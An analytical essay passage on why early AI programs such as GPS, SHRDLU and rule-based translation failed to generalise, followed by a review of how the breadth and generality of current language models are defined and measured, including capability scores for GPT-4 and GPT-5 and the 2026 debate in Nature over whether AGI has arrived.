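The word "general" can describe a method, a field or a system. GPS was a general method, meant to apply to any problem once someone had encoded that problem for it. The field was broad because it included many separate programs. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described AI as largely tackling one task after another, with crude programs at first and gradual refinements later. Game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis were separate strands of work. Defenders of today's forecasts claim that a single system is broad.

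A general method lets one system handle many kinds of problems only if each new problem takes little work to encode and the method can then solve it. The General Problem Solver met neither condition outside puzzles and elementary logic, so its use remained narrow despite its general design.

Premise 2 is also weakly worded. A program that does not extend to other fields lacks breadth by definition, so blaming the failure on a lack of breadth nearly restates it. The premise needs to identify what stopped researchers from turning a program for one task into a program for many. Critics at the time offered three causes: the number of possibilities grew too fast, the programs lacked everyday knowledge, and people had to write the representations by hand.

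### Combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and it asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, to assess the field. He spent two months reading and corresponding, and warned that his report was a "highly personal view". The Council published it in 1973. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) found respectable work in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system, though less than people had hoped. He was much more discouraged by the research meant to connect the two, which he called building robots and which included game-playing and blocks-world programs.

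Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments, and he thought researchers had failed to take it seriously. As a store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its elements grows far faster. Blocks make this easy to calculate, although Lighthill did not use this example. Suppose the blocks are all different, the table has unlimited room, and the positions of the stacks on the table don't matter. Three blocks can form one stack in 6 ways, a stack of two beside a single block in 6 ways, and three single blocks in 1 way, which makes 13 arrangements.

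For n blocks in k stacks, line up the blocks in any of n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Then cut the line into k pieces by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. Each piece is a stack. Since the order of the stacks does not matter, divide by k!. Adding up the results for every possible number of stacks gives the total:

arrangements = Σ (n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), for k from 1 to n

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps.

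| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to list them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | Far less than a second |
| 5 | 501 | Far less than a second |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | About a minute |
| 20 | About 3.3 × 10²⁰ | About ten million years |

Twenty blocks have nearly as many arrangements as checkers has positions. A computer a thousand times faster could list the arrangements of only about two more blocks in the same time. Lighthill reported that researchers in theorem-proving had met the same difficulty, with the combinatorial explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

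Despite these figures, a program can stack twenty blocks in at most about forty moves by unstacking everything and then building upward, which skips most of the arrangements. But a person has to find this shortcut and write it down. It relies on knowledge about blocks, so it does not help with chess or chemistry, which need their own shortcuts.

Lighthill wrote that the only methods that had worked were heuristic ones, which use stored human experience of the kind of problem in question. His best example was DENDRAL, whose developers had put a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player by 1972, but he gave most of the credit to the people who had designed the formula for scoring positions, with the machine contributing speed and reliability. He wrote that general problem-solving programs, by contrast, had always performed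 disappointingly on actual problems.

In his survey, the more general programs of the period did worse than the narrow ones. The successful programs had to be narrow, because they avoided the combinatorial explosion by using knowledge that applied to only one field.

James Lighthill admired SHRDLU and reported that it had revived many researchers' optimism, but he remained pessimistic. He pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for slow conversation about a table top. He thought the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject.

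Lighthill's survey has a mixed record as a forecast. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared completely out of reach and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted, but machines later did both. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by using, on a much larger scale, the two ingredients that Lighthill had described as modest, a human-designed scoring formula and fast search. He was right that nobody would build a general-purpose system in the twentieth century, when respected scientists were writing to him that one might arrive in the 1980s. The combinatorial explosion explains well why general search failed, but it does not imply that every hard task will resist a program that searches selectively.

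### Missing everyday knowledge

Machine translation failed for reasons that faster search would not have fixed. It had the earliest success in the field because programmers could easily store a dictionary and replace words one at a time. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation himself, recalled that many early researchers thought a working system was close. They had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. According to Dreyfus, five government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years, and the main result was learning how complicated language is. The National Academy of Sciences report, which Lighthill dates to 1966 rather than 1964, found little of use in the results.

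Bar-Hillel's best-known example is a child's toy box found "in the pen". An English reader knows at once that the pen is an enclosure for a small child, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. The sentence contains no grammatical clue to this. A translator into a language with different words for the two kinds of pen needs to know how big toy boxes and pens usually are, which a dictionary does not list.

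Researchers noticed the gap early. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper for a 1958 conference, McCarthy observed that programs could already attempt problems that demand high intelligence in people, but could not yet do some elementary verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. He proposed giving a program everyday facts as sentences in logic and letting it deduce what to do, for example to get from a desk at home to the airport. Bar-Hillel was in the audience, and the published version of the paper includes his objections. For Bar-Hillel, the decisive question was how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few it needed as premises. If it tried them in every combination, adding knowledge would cause the same combinatorial explosion that the knowledge was meant to prevent.

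In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a lecture that survives in notes, Dreyfus (1998) used a children's story from the work of the AI researcher Eugene Charniak to explain the difficulty. Janet and Penny are shopping for presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, and Penny warns her that Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. The kite mentioned closest to "it" is the one Jack already owns, but any four-year-old knows that Janet would return the new one.

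A programmer can store some of the background in a description of a typical birthday party, with a guest of honour and presents from shops. It is less clear where to store the fact that people do not want two of the same thing, since this is not specific to birthdays. It also has exceptions, such as banknotes, marbles and biscuits, and these have their own exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles. Dreyfus says that Minsky once expected about 100,000 facts to be enough for common sense, but a generation later thought the problem was the hardest science had ever taken on.

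Dreyfus concluded that common sense consists mostly of skills rather than facts, which is more than the example alone supports. Small children know a great deal about water because they have splashed, poured and spilled it, and he thought that no written theory of water would ever match their knowledge. He expanded his critique in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972). In the preface, Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, summarised Dreyfus's view that people "zero in" on what is relevant, whereas AI programs had enormous difficulty doing so unless someone had artificially constrained their surroundings.

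The failures in translation and story understanding are good evidence that the programs lacked everyday knowledge. They are weaker evidence that no program could acquire such knowledge, or that a program would need a body to acquire it. All these programs relied on knowledge that people typed in, so we can infer little from their record about a program that obtains it in some other way.

### Representations written by hand

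Pattern-recognition researchers stated the third difficulty most clearly. In a survey that Dreyfus quotes, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser wrote that a machine could get an adequate set of features only from a human programmer. A program for reading letters might test for a closed loop or a vertical stroke, but a person had to think of those tests first. Selfridge and Neisser called discovering new features the most important kind of learning, and said that no program at the time could do it. Dreyfus thought that even this might be too optimistic, because it assumed that finding features was the main obstacle. A program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler already generated and evaluated some of its own tests, but in his view it still recognised patterns by rigid enumeration and had none of the flexibility of human perception. More often the programmer supplied the features, as in Samuel's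 checkers program, which chose among features from Samuel's list.

The choice of representation can make a problem much easier to solve. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, Amarel studied how the formulation of a problem affects how efficiently a system solves it. His main example was the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which GPS also solved. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries.

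Suppose a programmer working on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle gives each of the six people a name. Each person is on one of two banks, and so is the boat, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible situations. But it makes no difference which missionary or which cannibal is where. A programmer who notices this can record only the number of each on the starting bank, from 0 to 3, and the position of the boat. That leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 situations, of which only 20 are safe. The programmer has removed more than four-fifths of the situations before the program runs. Amarel hoped to find procedures that would choose a good representation automatically, but in the 1960s this was still a goal.

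Dreyfus found the same division of labour in a version of GPS that could plan. Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted twelve rules of logic into eight "essential" ones, which change a formula substantially, and four "inessential" ones, which make changes such as swapping the order of two letters. The program first looked for a solution using only the essential rules and then filled in the rest. This is a sensible way to plan, but the three researchers had worked out for themselves which rules mattered, and Dreyfus argued that this insight was the most important part of solving the problem.

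The three difficulties are connected. A good representation limits the explosion, and the programmer needs everyday knowledge to decide what to put in it. In a toy domain, a person could deal with all three at once by leaving out almost everything. When researchers moved to a wider domain, they had to do that work again, and one person could do less of it by hand as the domain grew.

### The first-step fallacy

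Bar-Hillel's complaint about machine translation research also applies to other early AI work. Researchers had gone from no translation to a poor one, and they took this as proof that they were on the way to a good one. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy. When researchers treated a program that solved a simple version of a problem as progress toward solving the full problem, they assumed that the full problem was only more of the same, and they seldom argued for that assumption.

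Dreyfus built much of his 1965 paper on this point. He was replying to Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had defined progress in AI as displacement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus objected that by this definition, a man who has just climbed a tree is already on his way to the moon. The man has moved upward, but further climbing will only take him to the top of the tree.

As evidence, he traced a pattern of quick success followed by unexpected difficulty in several areas.

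- In chess, a program at Los Alamos played a legal game on a reduced board and beat a weak player in 1956. Nine years later, by his account, programs played just as badly on a full board. A ten-year-old novice had beaten the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves.
- In geometry, Herbert Gelernter's program proved simple theorems by 1959. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. None did.
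- In reading print, one researcher had promised in 1957 a device that would take in a whole page at a glance within about two years. In 1963 Oettinger still expected machines to manage only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

Dreyfus thought that the field faced a discontinuity rather than a continuum on which each step is harder than the last. He compared its progress to that of a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. He thought that people use forms of thinking that digital computers cannot imitate, and that significant progress on the harder kinds of task would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, more like the brain.

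Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in a long and angry draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of asking yes-or-no questions about matters of degree. Some computers could play chess to some extent, so Papert thought it made more sense to ask how well they played and how much computing they needed than whether they could play. He also objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

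Papert could also point to a chess game he had arranged in 1967, in which a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT easily beat Dreyfus. Papert thought several of the programs Dreyfus dismissed had been sound in design and merely full of bugs. Nearly all the programs Dreyfus dismissed came from an anthology of early papers published in 1963, so he had little evidence about later work.

Papert also corrected Dreyfus on the explosion in possible lines of play. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves, and he used this to explain why checkers had gone better than chess. But with about seven legal moves in a typical position, looking twenty moves ahead means examining 7²⁰, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁶, lines of play, which would take about 2,500 years at a million lines per second. Checkers does branch less than chess, for which Papert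 accepted a figure of about thirty moves per position. Looking six moves ahead involves about 118,000 lines in checkers and 729 million in chess. This is a large difference in quantity, but Papert saw no sign in it of two distinct kinds of thinking.

In some of his arguments, Dreyfus held machines to a higher standard than people. He wrote that a program for betting on horses would have to leave out some factors, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner, and would therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that people also leave things out unless they are superhumanly well informed.

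Papert thought that an outsider would easily mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas later contributors might work only on metals or mathematics. The flight at Kitty Hawk lasted only twelve seconds, but it mattered because the Wright brothers had designed an aircraft that a pilot could control.

Yet Papert conceded that a program that does just one thing well is not intelligent in the ordinary sense. He thought intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and from operations on it, so an intelligent system would have to be large, and nobody should expect a single programmer with limited access to a computer to build one. He saw money and the supply of talented people as the main barriers. His view amounts to a fourth diagnosis, that the early programs did not extend because they were tiny.

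Later history partly supports both Papert and Dreyfus. Papert was right about chess, where thirty more years of better programs and faster machines produced a champion. Dreyfus had used chess as one of his main examples of a discontinuity, so his confidence that "the boundary is near" was as badly founded as the optimism he attacked. But translation by hand-written rules and the attempt to write down common sense failed despite the money and effort spent on them. Neither Dreyfus's argument nor Papert's reply proved whether progress would be continuous. By 1992 the argument had cooled, and Dreyfus described his book as "a view of a bygone period of history" in the preface to a new edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992).

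The first flights at Kitty Hawk are grounds for a fair objection to the idea of a first-step fallacy, because they did lead to practical aircraft. Technologies that eventually worked began with feeble versions, and a critic who dismissed all early successes as irrelevant would have been wrong about both aeroplanes and chess. Pointing out the fallacy therefore shows that an early success is not enough to prove later success will follow, but it does not show that later success won't follow.

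An early success is good evidence of further success when someone can say what remains to be done and why more of the same will do it. This was possible in chess because the rules and the goal stayed the same from the first programs to Deep Blue, the programs all searched ahead and scored positions, and deeper search with better scoring generally gave better play. The progress was limited to chess, and Deep Blue could not play checkers or translate a sentence. In translation, a bigger dictionary did not help a program decide whether "pen" meant a writing tool or an enclosure, because the choice depended on information that dictionaries do not contain. These are only two cases, and the difference is much easier to see in hindsight, but they suggest that early success in a closed domain is better evidence of further success in that domain than of success in an open one.

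### Three questions for a later system

Premise 2 holds if "lacked breadth" is shorthand for the difficulties that kept the programs narrow. The precedent does not apply to a later system to the extent that the system has overcome those difficulties, and each difficulty suggests a question to ask of it.

A single success on a small example does not show whether the computing a system needs stays manageable as problems grow. To find out, the tester has to make the same kind of problem larger, from three blocks to ten and then twenty, and record how often the system succeeds and how much computing it uses. It also matters whether the system finds a shortcut, such as unstacking everything first, or a person has built it in.

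Good tests of a program's everyday knowledge depend on facts that nobody mentions, like the size of a toy box, and on rules with exceptions, like the one about second kites. They should include new cases as well as famous ones, because a programmer could have stored the right answer to Bar-Hillel's sentence without giving the program any knowledge of how big things are.

GPS could apply its method to a new problem only after a person had written out new objects, actions and differences, and a table to connect them. We can judge whether another system can take on a new problem without being rebuilt by listing everything people supply between one problem and the next. A description in ordinary words counts as very little help, while a new program or a specially prepared set of symbols counts as a great deal. People also help a system when they leave out details for its benefit without saying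 so, such as the curtains in the room in the monkey-and-bananas problem.

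## What breadth means and how it is measured

Premise 3 states that today's leading systems have breadth, meaning that one system performs well in a wide range of fields without anyone rebuilding it for each. To measure breadth, a tester has to choose a list of fields, how good a performance must be, and what counts as part of the system. A chatbot that answers exam questions in forty school subjects looks very broad if the list contains only school subjects, but much less broad if the list also includes remembering last week's conversation and keeping time to music.

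A system's measured breadth depends as much on the standard of performance as on the list of fields, so a claim that a system is broad means little without a stated standard. Suppose one system can do only beginners' exercises in twenty fields, while another works at a professional level in five and fails in the rest. The first covers more fields at a beginner's standard, twenty to five, but at a professional standard it covers none and the second still covers five.

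It is harder to decide what counts as part of the system, because developers now combine language models with search engines, calculators and other software. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this has an odd result, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For the argument from breadth, it seems fair to count tools that the system chooses for itself, since nobody has to intervene when it moves from one field to another. If a person adds a tool for one particular field, that should count as rebuilding the system.

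Generality is the ability to cope with tasks unlike those a system was built or trained for. A student who has memorised past papers in ten subjects has breadth but little generality. A bright ten-year-old who can learn an unfamiliar card game in an afternoon has generality, but performs at an adult standard in hardly any field. The distinction is especially important for language models because their training text covers almost every field that people write about, so good results in many fields may come from wide training rather than from an ability to handle new problems. A tester can separate the two only by using tasks that were not in the model's training data.

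Writers do not use "breadth" and "generality" consistently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), for example, in effect treats them as the same. It defines generality as the breadth of cognitive functions that a system can replicate, and measures it by scoring each domain 0, 0.5 or 1 and taking the unweighted average.

### Three accounts of general intelligence

Many researchers call their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they disagree about what general intelligence is. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a maze or a card game. Their score is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

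score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

A program that plays only one game scores well on one term of this sum and badly on most others, so its total stays low. The sum also includes environments that no developer has thought of, so a high score requires generality as well as breadth. But nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The weights are also debatable, because environments with short descriptions count the most, and a simple board game would probably outweigh running a hospital.

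François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They have the same skill, but on Chollet's account the faster learner is more intelligent, provided that it did not start with more relevant knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises Chollet's argument that a benchmark measures skill, and that a developer with enough training data can raise a system's skill without giving it any general capacity to reason. Chollet's account is therefore mainly about generality. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles with unfamiliar rules that the system has to work out.

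*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to defining general intelligence as breadth. It counts an AI as AGI once the system equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", where versatility means breadth and proficiency is the standard the system must reach. A practical advantage of this definition is that psychologists already have tests for many of the abilities involved.

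The three accounts can give different verdicts on the same system. A model that learned slowly from an enormous amount of data could match an educated adult on most tests and still do badly by Chollet's standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares the definitions by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues with an earlier one from Google DeepMind, and concludes that the three describe different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one.

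### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of human test results. The theory arranges mental abilities in levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

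Each broad ability is divided into narrower parts. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. A common-sense question might be whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and a science question might be about the shape of a molecule. Many of the tasks, such as repeating a short list of digits or recalling the gist of a story, are easy for people. They are included because a system can sometimes pass a hard exam by using a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another, and simple tasks reveal such weaknesses.

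The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
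| Working memory | Updating a list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning something and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
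| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 10 of those points coming from sight and hearing and 13 from mathematics and reasoning. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so conversations don't change them, whereas a new employee remembers what a colleague explained the day before. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

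This profile gives premise 3 qualified support. GPT-5 was broad by the standards of the General Problem Solver, since the same system dealt with calculus, essays and speech. That system included more than one model, because the tests used GPT-5's "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software sends each question to either a quicker or a slower model. But the software chooses automatically, so a user can move from calculus to essays without anyone rebuilding the system.

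The total score depends on which abilities are included and how much weight each gets. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to give priority to breadth, so speed counts as much as reasoning. They left out physical skills and touch because they wanted to measure only the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten abilities to two, reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge, to keep its equations manageable. That list has no separate entry for memory storage, so GPT-5's zero would be hidden within a wider category.

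The list may also omit some abilities, because the theory behind it is based on differences between people. If every healthy adult can do something equally well, scores don't vary and factor analysis cannot detect the ability. A machine might lack such an ability without losing any points. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including common sense and other abilities nearly everyone has, but nobody knows how much is still missing.

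### How far one gap counts

GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57, so their ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is 5.7 out of 10. The geometric mean is another kind of average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

The geometric mean is based on the product of the scores, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes it zero, however good the other scores are. A single point for memory storage would have raised the arithmetic mean only from 5.7 to 5.8, but the geometric mean from 0 to about 4.9.

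Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean makes uneven systems look too good because strength in one ability can make up for a complete lack of another. In people, he points out, the abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable long-term memory. He therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

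average(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. For two scores of 9 and 1, these averages are 5, 3 and 1.8. As p becomes very large and negative, the result approaches the lowest score.

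Fourati calculates the average for every value of p from −1 to 1 and then takes the mean of the results, so he doesn't have to choose a single p. On a graph, this corresponds to the area under the curve. He applied the method to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, but used a GPT-5 total of 58 rather than 57.

| Model | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Combined measure |
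|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 in this table because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. The result depends heavily on the size of that number. If the number were a million times smaller, the mean would be about 4.

The combined measure is also very strict. By the same calculation, a system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would average 90 but score only about 38 on this measure. Fourati shows that raising one low score can also have a large effect. His hypothetical successor to GPT-5 differs from it only in scoring 30 out of 100 for memory storage, but does much better on his measure.

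As support, he notes that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's score of 7 is also close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. These matches are weak evidence, because he uses a different test for each model and there is no particular reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to agree. Newer models have also scored far higher on ARC-AGI-type puzzles, so a match with 2025 scores may not last.

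Which average to use depends on the purpose. A system that cannot keep a beat can still translate a contract, but one that forgets everything overnight would be a poor choice to run a two-year research project, however well it reasons. The arithmetic mean is a reasonable summary of how much a system covers. For a claim of human-level AI, the lowest scores matter more, because a single missing ability could rule out a large part of a person's intellectual work.

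### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, do not combine scores into a single total. Their framework, published in March 2026, also lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The researchers leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it separately.

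The proposed method tests a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that they cannot have appeared in the system's training data, and an independent party should check the results. A large sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education does the same tasks under the same conditions. The result is a profile showing what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

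This comparison with people is the framework's main improvement. Readers can tell from a percentile how many adults would do better at visual processing, but not from a score of 4 out of 10. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks, and they think a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real-world settings.

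The second of these levels is more demanding than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median in any one faculty, but if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. The true share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it is still well below half. An AI could therefore miss this standard and still have a more balanced profile than most people.

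The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, so the framework does not yet provide evidence for or against premise 3. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Learning is the faculty most relevant to Chollet's account, so good tests are scarcest in one of the areas where breadth and generality are most likely to differ.

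### What a common factor would show

Another way to study breadth is to compare many models on many benchmarks. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI by putting scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance between models. If it captures 90% of the variance, one number for each model is nearly enough to reconstruct the table.

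*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. At one extreme, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards. At the other, one ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

A common factor can exist even when no model is broad. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 out of 100 in translation, and 15, 25 and 35 in programming. One factor explains all the differences between them, yet none is good at either task. A task that every model fails, such as storing long-term memories, has no effect on the factor because the scores don't vary. A common factor would still suggest that whatever improves a model in one field also improves it in others. Forecasters could then expect gains on existing tests to extend to similar tests that nobody has tried yet.

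The studies do find a strong common factor.

- Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor with 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.
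- Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, found one component with 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science.

In people, the corresponding share is usually 40–60%. The higher figures for AI do not mean that models have more general intelligence than people. As Krakauer points out, researchers test people from a natural population, whereas each new model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones. If new models do better than old ones on everything, all the scores will rise together, even if developers improved each skill separately. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

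Krakauer distinguishes between a factor that summarises test results and one that causes them. The studies establish the first kind. To establish the second, researchers would need to show that a shared mechanism, rather than shared training data or the passage of time, produces the correlations. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that their results were better described as achievement than as intelligence, because they found little evidence of an ability to reason about new problems.

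*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% partly as a criticism of current testing, because it means that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A model that passes ten such tests may have shown only one ability, so counting the benchmarks it passes can exaggerate its breadth. Krakauer's five tests are also all written exams of some kind, and none involves hearing, or remembering something for a week.

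Krakauer also asks whether the common factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that. The last figure comes from only four models, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can shift the result considerably. Krakauer says there are too few data to confirm a second factor.

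*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, provides better evidence that a single number misses differences between models. Models with similar overall scores have visibly different profiles across its seven cognitive categories. This is compatible with a strong common factor, since two models can be equally good on average but have different weak points.

### The dispute in *Nature*

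In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes to the title question of their *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four are academics in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the claim earlier. It contrasted early systems that concentrated on a single task with today's models, and said that generality "has already been achieved".

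Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, who described the Comment for their university, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They then consider three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think current models meet the first two levels and that the third is too much to ask, since hardly any human meets it.

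Chen and colleagues argue mainly from fairness. They see no reason to judge machines differently from people, whose intelligence we judge from what they say and do because we cannot look inside their heads. They also argue that a machine should not have to be perfect, master every field or think as people do, because no person is perfect or masters every field, and the human way of thinking may be only one among many.

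They also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good a player as someone who got there in a year. This is true of chess, where the rules stay the same, but it is less convincing for general intelligence, because someone facing a new kind of problem may not have ten years to learn how to solve it.

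Philosophers raised other objections on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the definition refers to human tasks, but that the Comment dismisses a demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough table of questions and ready-made answers could in principle match any written performance without being intelligent. He added that knowing a human brain produced the behaviour is relevant when we infer intelligence from it. For a forecast, the more practical point is that a table of answers to old questions fails on new ones, and tests with new questions can detect that failure whatever one thinks about the nature of intelligence.

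Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, went further and argued that we can already explain what language models do without any appeal to intelligence, because engineers built them to predict text. But knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the Comment's writers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's standard also seems to imply that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

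The reply most relevant to the argument from breadth is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's longer version of their response in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations, and that success on a fixed set of tests does not establish this. Developers can train a model on the tests themselves or on very similar material. In the medical studies they cite, models gave accurate answers even when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes. A model that does not need the key information is probably not answering the way the test's designers intended.

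Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input stated that the matter was uncertain. Comparing only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

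Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. This estimate is a forecast, and firms can be slow to adopt even a very capable technology.

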